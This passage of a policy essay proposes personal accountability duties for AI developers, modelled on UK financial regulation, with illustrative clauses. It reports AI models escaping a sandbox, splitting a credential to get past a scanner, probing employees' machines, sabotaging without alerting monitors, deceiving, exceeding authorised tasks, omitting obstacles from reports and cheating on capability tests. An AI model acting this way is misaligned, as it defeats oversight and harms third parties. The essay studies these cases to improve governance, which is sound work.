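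The FCA discourages firms from sharing a duty and wants a reason when they divide one. Responsible Finance, a British trade body, turned the FCA's proposed guidance into questions for firms in its *Briefing on SMCR proposed guidance on statements of responsibilities* (2018). According to the briefing, a firm that shares a duty should ask whether it has explained why, and whether the duty clearly sits with the person who is ultimately responsible. The second question is harder to answer honestly, because companies often share a duty to avoid deciding who that person is.

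In its older guidance on dividing up management responsibilities, *Apportionment of responsibilities* (2024), the FCA normally expects joint holders to act jointly and considers one or two people appropriate for most firms. Requiring joint action is tolerable for releasing a model, since a disagreement only delays the release, but it would be dangerous for withdrawing one, because a disagreement would leave the model running. If there must be two holders, the duty should require both to agree before the company releases a model and allow either to withdraw it.

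When a duty is divided between managers, the boundary between their parts should be easy to verify. "Until anyone outside the research team can use the model" is better than "until the product team takes over", because the company's access records will show when outside access began, while the two teams may remember the date of a takeover differently. Under the FCA's *Statements of responsibilities* (2024), a firm must submit a revised statement to the regulator after a significant change, which may include dividing or sharing a duty that one person used to hold, or ceasing to share it.

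### A template for AI duties

These points suggest that a duty at an AI developer should have nine elements. UK entries rarely contain all nine, partly because other parts of the rulebook cover the missing ones.

| Element | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Which part of the company's work the duty concerns | The holder says the harm lay outside her area |
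| Verb | Whether she decides, manages, monitors or protects | She watches work that nobody was leading |
| Scope | Which models, companies and countries the duty covers | Internal or foreign work escapes it |
| Trigger | Which events require her to act | She waits for a regular review while the danger grows |
| Decision right | What she can approve, refuse, stop or reverse | She takes the blame for other people's choices |
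| Information and resources | What the company must give her | She cannot find out what is happening |
| Limits on delegation | Which tasks she must perform herself | The real decision moves to a junior employee |
| Exclusions | What belongs to someone else | Two managers each rely on the other |
| Records | What she must write down and keep | Nobody can later show what she knew |

Triggers and decision rights are the main additions to the UK pattern. Most UK duties run continuously, so they need no trigger. Senior bankers also usually get their authority from their posts, whereas a safety executive at an AI developer may not.

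A statement of responsibilities should describe the parts of the firm's affairs that a manager runs. The FCA's *Summary of feedback received* explains that these do not normally include compliance with individual laws, such as those on health and safety. Managers answer for those laws within their own areas. If an AI developer made one lawyer responsible for "compliance with AI law", its head of research could believe that the law was no longer her concern. The FCA's list does include some compliance duties, such as the one for client assets, but that duty works because it covers a fairly self-contained set of rules about one activity.

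### Rewriting "responsible for AI safety"

A company might first draft a duty as "The chief safety officer is responsible for AI safety." The word "safety" could cover weapons, cyberattacks, biased answers or a model that ignores its operators. After an incident, the officer could deny that the harm was a safety matter, even though the regulator could count any harm as one. The duty is also too large for one person. The FCA's *SYSC 26.9 Who functions should be allocated to* tells firms not to give anyone a wider range of responsibilities than that person can carry out effectively.

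The first improvement is to name a specific activity: "The chief safety officer is responsible for the safeguards that stop the company's models from helping users to make biological weapons." This wording makes it fairly easy to see which staff and tests are involved. But "is responsible for" still doesn't specify whether the officer builds the safeguards or reads reports about them. If she is to run the work, the drafter should replace "is responsible for" with "manages the design, testing and upkeep of".

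The clause should cover every route by which outsiders can reach the model, because many people use it through another company's product, which may apply different safeguards. It also needs a trigger for review, since a yearly review would come too late if users found a way round the safeguards in the first week.

The officer now knows what to do but may lack the authority to do it. Suppose she learns on a Friday evening that a widely shared trick defeats the safeguards. If she needs the head of product's agreement to restrict the model, the head of product really controls that decision. The clause should let her restrict the model at once and should say who can overrule her. The remaining elements keep her job feasible and limit the excuses she can give the regulator.

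The result might read as follows. It is an illustration and comes from no law or company policy.

1. The holder manages the design, testing and upkeep of the safeguards that stop the company's models from helping users to make biological weapons.
2. The duty covers every model that people outside the company can use, whichever group company or business partner supplies it.
3. The holder must review the safeguards before a model first becomes available, before any change that could weaken them, and within 24 hours of a credible report that users can get round them.
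4. The holder may restrict or suspend a model's answers on this subject without anyone's consent. Only the chief executive may reverse her decision, in writing and with reasons.
5. The company must give the holder the test results, usage records, staff and computing power that she needs for the duty.
6. The holder may delegate testing but not the decision to weaken a safeguard. She supervises anyone who performs delegated work.
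7. The duty does not include deciding whether to release a model or protecting its weights. The responsibilities map must name the managers who hold those duties.
8. The holder must record each review, each restriction and each request for resources that the company refuses, and must keep the records for five years.

This is mainly a process duty with a decision right attached. The holder does not guarantee that no user will ever succeed. If the chief executive reverses a restriction, he answers for that choice, and the written reasons will show why he made it. The record of refused requests helps the holder as much as the regulator, because it shows whether she asked for the machines that would have detected the problem.

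The 24 hours and the five years are placeholders. A more serious weakness of the clause is that its detailed list of triggers lets people argue that an unlisted event did not count. A regulator could reduce this problem by putting the activity, scope, decision right and exclusions in the binding duty and the rest in guidance, which it can usually revise faster. But guidance binds less firmly, and the holder may need the promise of resources to be binding when she asks for computing power that the head of research also wants.

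### The UK debate over a separate duty for AI

In an October 2022 discussion paper, UK regulators asked whether AI needs a prescribed responsibility of its own, although they were thinking of banks and insurers that use AI. The paper as a whole received 54 responses. *FS2/23* (2023), the Bank of England's summary of them, reports that most respondents did not think such a responsibility would help.

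Several argued that a firm uses AI in too many ways, or that existing duties and statements of responsibilities already covered those uses or could. Many wanted the managers of each business area to remain accountable for the AI they used. Some objected that a special duty would not be neutral between technologies. Two thought it would overburden the chief operations officer, who would probably receive it.

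The minority thought a separate duty would give firms a reason to take accountability for AI seriously, and two responses suggested its holder could be a useful single contact for regulators. The majority view deserves some weight because these firms know how the regime works in practice. But about a fifth of the respondents were banks and nearly a quarter were industry bodies, and their executives, or their members' executives, would have had to take on the new duty. The Bank of England gave no vote count on this question and announced no policy.

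Banks could also assign some of this responsibility through their framework for managing model risk, the risk of harm from faulty or misused models. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) proposed that a bank make the most appropriate existing senior manager responsible for the whole framework. AI then falls under the same framework as the bank's other models.

The FCA later commissioned one of its executive directors to review AI in consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and reported that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. Mills agreed that the model works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or decide on its recommendations. It works less well when AI prepares actions that a person only authorises, and even less well when AI acts within set limits while a person monitors it. The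 manager is still accountable, but may find it hard to show that she had meaningful control. Mills suggested clearer guidance on the reasonable steps that managers should take.

The lawyers Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) note in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that Mills recommended no new senior management functions. This does not fully settle the question from 2022, because someone who already holds such a function could still take on a new prescribed responsibility. But his preference for guidance over new rules is consistent with the earlier responses.

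### Whether the objections apply to AI developers

The objection about too many uses is much weaker at a company that builds AI. A bank may use AI to detect fraud, assess borrowers and answer customers, with a different manager running each of these. A developer's most dangerous activities are fewer, and identifiable teams carry them out. The objection still applies to a single duty called "AI", which at a developer would cover almost the entire company, and this is a reason to write several duties, each for one activity.

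The argument that existing duties already cover AI depends on a list of duties, which banks have. Developers instead have the EU Code and their own policies, which leave the company to decide much of who is responsible for what. The argument for technology-neutral rules also fails here. Financial rules can treat a loan the same way whether a clerk or a computer approves it, but a regulator would supervise a frontier developer because of the technology it makes. A drafter should still avoid terms that may become outdated. For example, a duty to protect "whatever a person would need to copy in order to run the model" would continue to apply if developers changed how they store what a model has learned.

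The points about local managers and overwork apply to developers almost unchanged. They are good reasons to spread the duties among managers, but not to drop them. A chief safety officer who collected every duty would be as overburdened as the chief operations officer, and the heads of research and product could stop worrying about the risks they create. The FCA tells firms to give each duty to the manager most closely linked to it and not to give one person too many.

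In one respect, personal duties suit developers better than banks. Many firms told Mills that they expected to answer for results despite having little view of, or control over, the models they bought. A developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and can usually withdraw it from its own services. Its executives cannot predict everything the model will do, but they have far more control over it than a bank that buys access to it. Mills also thought that personal accountability could restrain financial firms in a technological arms race, when they might otherwise pursue growth at all costs and treat penalties as a business expense. That argument seems at least as strong for the AI developers in that race.

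His concern about autonomous AI applies to developers too. If a developer lets an AI agent test the safeguards and draft the review, the manager who signs it may be approving work she has not understood. Kirk and colleagues advise financial firms that saying a person remains in the loop is unlikely to be enough, and that they should document what this person does and when she can intervene. The illustrative clause could require the holder to examine a sample of the failed tests herself before she agrees to weaken a safeguard, and to record which ones she examined.

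## Release and deployment decisions

Releases are easy to identify, but a manager whose only duty is to approve them could disclaim responsibility for other decisions that can do harm. Before a release, the developer decides to train the model and, usually, to let its own staff use it. Afterwards, it may connect the model to new tools or loosen a safeguard that annoys customers.

### The decisions a duty must cover

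| Decision | What the company cannot undo | Evidence it has at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a high-risk training run | Anything the model does outside its test environment, and any theft of the weights | Results from earlier models and tests of unfinished versions |
| Let staff use the model (internal deployment) | Damage to company systems, and anything the model sends outside | Laboratory tests, but no record of ordinary work |
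| Give selected outsiders access | What they learn or build with it | Tests and the experience of staff |
| Release it generally | Attacks or other harm by users, and imitations that rivals train on its answers | The same, plus reports from the first outside users |
| Publish the weights | The publication itself, since anyone may keep a copy | The same, plus attempts to retrain the model for harmful uses |
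| Connect it to new tools | Actions it takes with them, such as sending messages or deleting files | Mostly tests of the model without those tools |
| Remove or loosen a safeguard | Harm that occurs while protection is weaker | Records of what the safeguard blocked, rightly or wrongly |
| Withdraw it, wholly or partly | Work that users lose, though the company can usually restore access | Early incident reports, which may be wrong or incomplete |

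Evidence about a model usually improves between training and general release, as more people are exposed to it. This is a good argument for releasing in stages, since each stage tests the model in conditions that earlier tests could only imitate. The argument is weaker for publishing the weights, because the company can no longer take the model back, even if it learns a great deal from how people use it.

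Some models may never be released to the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays interviews by the news site Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. A duty that began at release would never apply to such a model, however many employees used it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes a better approach, requiring safeguards during development if a model reaches the framework's "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

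A safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Monitoring a model uses computing power, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20 per cent. False alarms also interrupt legitimate work, so engineers keep adjusting the monitor. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but together they may cause the monitor to miss behaviour it caught at launch. The duty should therefore require a fresh decision whenever a safeguard performs worse than it did when the manager approved the release, whatever the cause.

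Withdrawing a model should require less proof than releasing one, because waiting for good evidence before a release loses the company money and delays some benefits, while waiting for it before suspending a dangerous model lets the harm continue. The duty should also cover unreleased models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a control system at OpenAI that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. With such a system, most of the delay would come from finding someone with the authority to give the order.

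### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the EU Code of Practice provides a test for these decisions. A company sets out in advance how it will judge whether systemic risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. It then proceeds with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then reassess the risks. The test therefore covers training and internal use as well as release.

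OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it treats a single round of capability testing as showing the least a model can do, because better tools and prompting may draw out more. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold only because it could not rule this out. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

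A prescribed responsibility should include listing in advance the events that would undermine the manager's approval. If one of them happens, she has to decide again rather than rely on the old approval.

Under the Code's test, the company writes its own criteria, so an executive who cannot meet a criterion before the launch date may be tempted to change it. The person who judges a model should therefore not be able to revise the criteria alone, and any revision while a decision is pending should go to the board.

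OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It would seem not to cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, although the Preparedness Framework might still apply.

### Three ways to allocate the decision

The chief executive could make release decisions on the advice of specialists, which is close to OpenAI's arrangement. This gives the duty to someone who can certainly stop a release. But he also raises money and promises growth to investors, so he has more reason than other managers to want favourable advice. He cannot study every change to a safeguard and would have to delegate many decisions, perhaps including one that proves disastrous. After a bad release, he could argue that he had followed the experts, and they could reply that they had only advised him.

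Alternatively, the head of product could decide, and a safety executive could veto the decision. The head of product knows what customers will do with the model, and the veto gives the safety executive a power that the monitoring executive lacks under the EU Code. However, using a veto is unpleasant, so a safety executive who blocks one launch may hesitate to block the next, and the head of product may come to treat the absence of a veto as proof that a model is safe. The head of product also has little to do with training runs or research use, so the company would need another decision-maker for those.

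The company could also require signatures from both executives. Like a veto, this lets the safety executive stop a release. But with a veto, the release goes ahead while she is ill, overworked or undecided. If the company needs her signature, it has to wait, which is the safer default for a step it cannot undo.

When two people sign the same statement, as with Anthropic's risk reports, each can still blame the other. A company can make this harder by having them sign different statements. The head of product could certify what the company will release, to whom and with which safeguards, and the safety executive could certify that the risks of that exact release are acceptable. If the model then reached customers without one of the safeguards, the false statement would clearly be the head of product's.

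Whichever design a company chooses, the chief executive will probably decide the hardest cases, because he can usually overrule or replace the other two. The design matters mostly because it determines what he has to do, and put in writing, to get his way.

### Three decisions at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has described several of its recent decisions in enough detail to test these designs. One concerned a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company gave some staff monitored access and found the model behaving in ways that testing had not revealed.

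In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions that came with the task suggested posting them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in their own entries. Another time, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to get past the scanner.

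OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including an attempt to enter other employees' machines and a command that timed out but could otherwise have killed every process within the model's reach.

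OpenAI deserves credit for pausing access and publishing an account of what happened. But it writes "we" throughout and names no decision-maker. The public does not know who approved the internal use, who restored it, or who decided that the missed cases were minor. Restoring access was a harder decision than pausing it, since somebody had to accept safeguards that were known to miss some cases. With a statement of responsibilities, a regulator would have known before the first incident which manager was responsible for that decision. The regulator would also need the manager's written reasons to understand how she reached it.

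The model was not yet a product, so it would have made little sense for the head of product to decide, and a chief executive might barely have heard of a limited internal trial. Signatures from both the head of research and a safety executive would have been more practical, provided that either could still pause access alone.

The release of GPT-6 Astra involved a longer series of decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.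 With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The evidence at that point was mostly encouraging. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier model tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry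 out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors.

Neither post names the person who weighed these results and judged the risks acceptable. A statement of responsibilities could have shown who was answerable for restarting the training run, for the general release and for the limits on the cyber functions. One executive may have been answerable for all three. If not, a regulator would want to know that before the restarted run caused any problems.

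This release also shows why an executive should be able to approve a release on conditions as well as veto it. OpenAI released some functions widely and others narrowly. An executive with only a veto would have to threaten the whole launch to have some functions restricted.

New evidence arrived within a month. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, and the results do not show how the public version would behave with its safeguards. Still, they were less reassuring than OpenAI's own results, and a manager with a continuing duty would have had to decide whether to maintain her approval.

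On 28 September, the day of that report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to exceeding its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining these shortcomings, but does not report who made the decision. Jain may have blocked the release, advised against it or explained the chief executive's decision.

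According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain also said that OpenAI wanted models to be safe inside the company but had an "extremely high bar" for those it shipped to users. The statement leaves open whether staff could continue to use GPT-6.1 Astra and, if so, who approved that. A list of responsibilities that treated internal deployment as a separate decision would have required OpenAI to answer both questions.

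Identifying who made a cautious decision can be useful later, as it would have been when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers the new model and a smaller one. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had said it shelved GPT-6.1 partly because that model reported its work poorly. The new model may well have been better than GPT-6.1, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than the earlier deception. With a named decision-maker and written reasons for both decisions, a regulator could check whether the model was better or the standard was lower.

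### Commercial pressure and overruling

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, so it can evidently resist commercial pressure some of the time, but that pressure is considerable. Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that trailing companies have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The article mentions no court finding that supports the allegation.

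Investors do not always push for speed. Jackson also sees signs that they react badly to talk of safety problems, which could make a company more careful or just quieter about those problems. A regulator could at least stop a company from tying the decision-maker's bonus to a launch date or to revenue from the model. Share ownership is harder to address, because senior staff often own shares and would gain from a successful launch even without such a bonus.

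A chief executive can usually get a release approved without formally overruling the safety executive. He can ask her to look at the results again, shorten the time for testing or replace her with someone more agreeable. She should record her view of the release before she discusses it with the people responsible for the launch. If she later changes her mind, she should record the new evidence that persuaded her. A regulator could also require the company to report her removal if it comes soon after she refuses to approve a release.

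The person judging a model may keep her job but lose the staff she relies on. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, a regulator should not have to rely on newspapers to learn whether the person judging a model still has a team.

It should remain possible to formally overrule a safety executive, since the executive can be wrong and someone has to settle disagreements. But the board should receive both sides' reasons before the release, while it can still intervene.

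### Whether a veto needs reasons

An executive with a veto should be able to stop a release at once, but should have to explain her reasons within a few days. Early warnings are often vague, and an executive who must prove her case before stopping a release will probably stop too few. However, if she never gives reasons, nobody can tell when the company has fixed the problem, and she can quietly drop her objection under pressure.

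A more serious defect of a bare veto is that the manager never has to explain why she did not use it. After a bad release, a regulator cannot tell from "I did not object" whether she understood the test results or even read them. She should have to give reasons for allowing a release as well as for blocking one, which in practice means that each release needs her signature as a second approval.

OpenAI's latest process still leaves some doubt about who must review a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before it reaches outside users. These reviews are a meaningful control, but the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group, so a company in a hurry could skip that step. A prescribed responsibility should make the advisory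 group's review compulsory for OpenAI's most capable models.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any law or company policy. It requires two signatures to go ahead but only one to stop, and it lets the chief executive openly overrule a refusal.

1. The holder decides whether the company may take any of these steps with a covered model: start or resume a training run, let staff use the model, give outsiders access, publish its weights, connect it to new tools, or weaken a safeguard.
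2. A covered model is one that has reached a capability level on the regulator's list, or that the company cannot rule out reaching it, including during training. It does not matter whether the company plans to release the model.
3. Before approving a step, the holder must consult the company's safety advisers and record why she judges the remaining risks acceptable. The manager responsible for capability assessments must certify that the evidence applies to the version, tools and safeguards concerned. To weaken a safeguard, the holder also needs the written consent of the manager who runs it.
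4. The holder may attach conditions to an approval. She must list the events that would undermine it, and must renew or withdraw it within 48 hours of learning of one.
5. Either the holder or the manager responsible for capability assessments may stop a training run or suspend a model without anyone's consent. Whoever does so must give written reasons within three working days. The company may resume only after a new approval.
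6. Only the chief executive may overrule a refusal. He must send the board his reasons and the holder's at least five working days before the company takes the step. He then answers for the decision.
7. The holder's pay may not depend on the date of a release or on revenue from it. The company must tell the regulator if it removes her within six months of a refusal.
8. The duty does not include running capability assessments, protecting model weights or reporting incidents. The responsibilities map must name the managers who hold those duties.
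9. The holder must keep her first written view, the advice she received and her final decision for five years.

The clause does not define an acceptable risk, so the company or the regulator must set the criteria elsewhere. It also does not specify who should hold the duty. If the company gave it to the chief executive, paragraph 6 would let him overrule himself, so the board would have to take over the power to overrule. Connecting a model to a harmless new tool would need the same approval as publishing its weights, which could overwhelm the duty holder with minor requests unless the regulator exempted routine changes.

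The clause also leaves the decision to the company. Jackson thinks it negligent to rely on any private company to judge whether its own model is safe enough, and wants governments to be able to assess models and decide. If a regulator gained that power, paragraph 6 would have to change, because a chief executive could no longer make the final decision. The regulator would still need a named manager to answer for the evidence the company submitted.

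## Capability assessments

Much of the evidence behind a release decision comes from capability assessments, in which a developer tests what a model can do, including whether it can perform dangerous tasks, and judges what the results mean. A responsibility for "carrying out capability assessments" covers four jobs, and a manager could do one well while neglecting another.

### Four tasks in one phrase

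The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has provisions on each of the four.

| Task | What the Code expects | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test, and when | Light tests at set points, such as a stage of training; a full assessment before the model goes on the market; some open-ended testing for surprises | The company tests only for familiar dangers, or too late to change anything |
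| Running the tests | Enough effort to match what people misusing the model could get out of it | Poor tools or a software fault make the model look less able than it is |
| Judging whether the model has crossed a threshold | Measurable levels of risk, applied with a safety margin | Someone reads an ambiguous result in the convenient way |
| Reporting the result | All relevant results, the scoring method, and at least five random samples of the model's work from each test | Decision-makers see a score without the doubts about it |

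The second task is hard because one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Specialists call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". The Code also expects testers to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Half-hearted testing usually produces a low score, which is what the company hopes to see, so nobody has much reason to look for the mistake.

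The same manager can be responsible for both choosing and running the tests, because the people who build tests know best what those tests can measure. The main danger is that this manager leaves out an awkward test or schedules it too late. A regulator can reduce that risk by setting some of the test subjects and dates itself.

The manager who decides on release should not also judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, because she could avoid a hard decision about a dangerous model by finding that it fell just short. The manager who ran the tests is better placed to make that judgement, since she knows which results to distrust. She will be inclined to think her own tests adequate, so somebody else has to check her method, but arranging that check is easier than giving a second executive the same knowledge of the tests.

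The person who makes the judgement should also sign the report. If a communications or policy team wrote it, they might edit out the doubts. One manager can therefore be responsible for all four tasks, provided she does not run research or product or decide on release.

### The UK duty on stress tests

The closest model for capability assessments in UK financial regulation is entry (s) on the FCA's list of prescribed responsibilities. The manager who holds it is responsible for managing the firm's internal stress tests, which estimate how the firm would fare in a severe shock, such as a market crash. The manager is also responsible for "ensuring the accuracy and timeliness" of the information that regulators receive for stress testing. The entry applies only to firms subject to a particular set of rules on capital and liquidity planning.

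The holder has to answer for a test her staff ran carelessly, a wrong figure in the return, or results that arrived too late to be useful. She does not promise that the firm would survive a crash or that its losses would match the estimate, so she could perform the duty perfectly at a firm that failed every test. This arrangement suits AI developers, because a capability test is also an estimate of what would happen in conditions the tester can only imitate.

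For AI, the wording should change to require the holder to disclose what might make a result wrong. Otherwise, a developer could accurately report that its model failed nine tasks out of ten without adding that a software fault caused half of the failures. This disclosure matters less in finance, because stress tests have established rules and a balance sheet cannot detect that it is being tested, as a model might.

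Entry (s) also mentions only information for regulators. At an AI developer, the executives who decide on release need the results at least as much, and before they decide. The Code is rather weak on timing. A company must give the AI Office its report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. If the company supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, it may send the full version up to 15 business days later. By then, the company has already decided to release the model.

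### What a manager can vouch for

In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its test showed how uncertain a careful measurement can be. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It sometimes exploited a flaw in the test environment, for example to find the expected answer, instead of solving the task. The capability estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

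| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. After discarding the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure was far above the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

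How much the treatment of cheating matters depends on where the threshold is. In its example safety framework, METR suggests one danger level for models that can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. The June test used different tasks. If a developer had set an eight-hour threshold for those tasks, all three estimates would have been above it, although the lowest interval starts at five hours. Whether the model crossed a 40-hour threshold would have depended on how cheating was treated. A manager should therefore choose her scoring rule before seeing the results, and also report the results under other reasonable rules.

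METR still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was probably sensible, but the time-horizon test had not established it, and a good report separates such judgements from what the test established. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the lower High threshold. This is a stronger claim than METR's, though OpenAI may have had good evidence for it.

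A manager can vouch for which version of a model her staff tested, what tools and how much effort they used, how they scored the results, and what they left untested. She cannot guarantee that nobody will ever get more capability out of the model, or that it will behave the same way outside the tests. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and warned that much less misbehavior in a future model could mean that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that tests before release cannot settle whether a model has done so without deep access to a company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems.

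### Answering for a wrong result

All this suggests that the duty should cover the method, the disclosure of uncertainty and the timing, as it does for stress tests, and not whether the result proves correct. The obvious objection is that the holder could escape responsibility for a wrong result. Suppose she reports that a model cannot help a novice break into a hospital's network, and a month later a novice uses it to do so. If her tests followed good practice and her report listed the doubts and arrived on time, she has a complete defence, and no one is responsible for the most important error.

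Holding the manager responsible for whether her capability assessments are correct would have worse effects. Her safest course would be to find that every model had crossed every threshold. Some extra caution might be welcome, but users would face unnecessary restrictions, and colleagues would soon ignore her warnings. She might also write reports too vague to be proved wrong.

The objection still has some force, because a whole industry can settle on a weak method and then cite common practice as its defence. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a company's safety margin to take account of uncertainties in its assessments, and gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A manager can take account of past accuracy only if someone records it. The duty should therefore require her to compare each judgement with what people later find the model can do, and to explain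 the errors in writing. One wrong result would not be a breach, but if she had underestimated four models in a row and kept the same method for the fifth, she would struggle to claim that she had taken reasonable steps. Some serious errors would still go unpunished, but that seems acceptable if it means the manager has no reason to hide her doubts in her reports.

### Skill and independence

Research teams are usually the best at testing models. The Code calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question, and lists a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as indications of suitable expertise. The teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and should have engineers to look for faults that could lower the model's score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. At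 a frontier AI developer, many of the people who meet these standards work for the head of research, who wants the model to go ahead.

The Code's safe harbour makes an executive outside research and product responsible for conducting risk assessments. This condition applies only to the executive, so researchers could still run tests on loan to the assessment manager, who would set their tasks and judge their performance during the loan. She would need her own computing budget. She could also have a second team try to beat the first team's scores on a sample of tests, since doing so easily would show that the first team had not tried hard enough.

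The Code also requires evaluation by independent outsiders, unless the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally, reaches its conclusions free from the company's control, and has contractual safeguards protecting that freedom.

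METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fell somewhat short of this. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The two organisations had informally agreed that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, though it considered the exercise a valuable step. A regulator could protect OpenAI's legitimate interest in confidentiality and still receive the full findings by making the assessment manager answerable for the terms of the evaluator's contract. Those terms should let the evaluator send the regulator all its findings, including any left out of the public version.

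### When a test does the harm

Tests of hacking ability are dangerous in themselves. The tester gives a model a target, removes safeguards that would normally stop it from attacking, and sets a task that rewards persistence. If the barrier between the test and the internet fails, the model may attack somebody's real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began in July, after OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found six in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of what the company calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that had supplied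 the test environment.

The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. One carried on, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. The earliest incident dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

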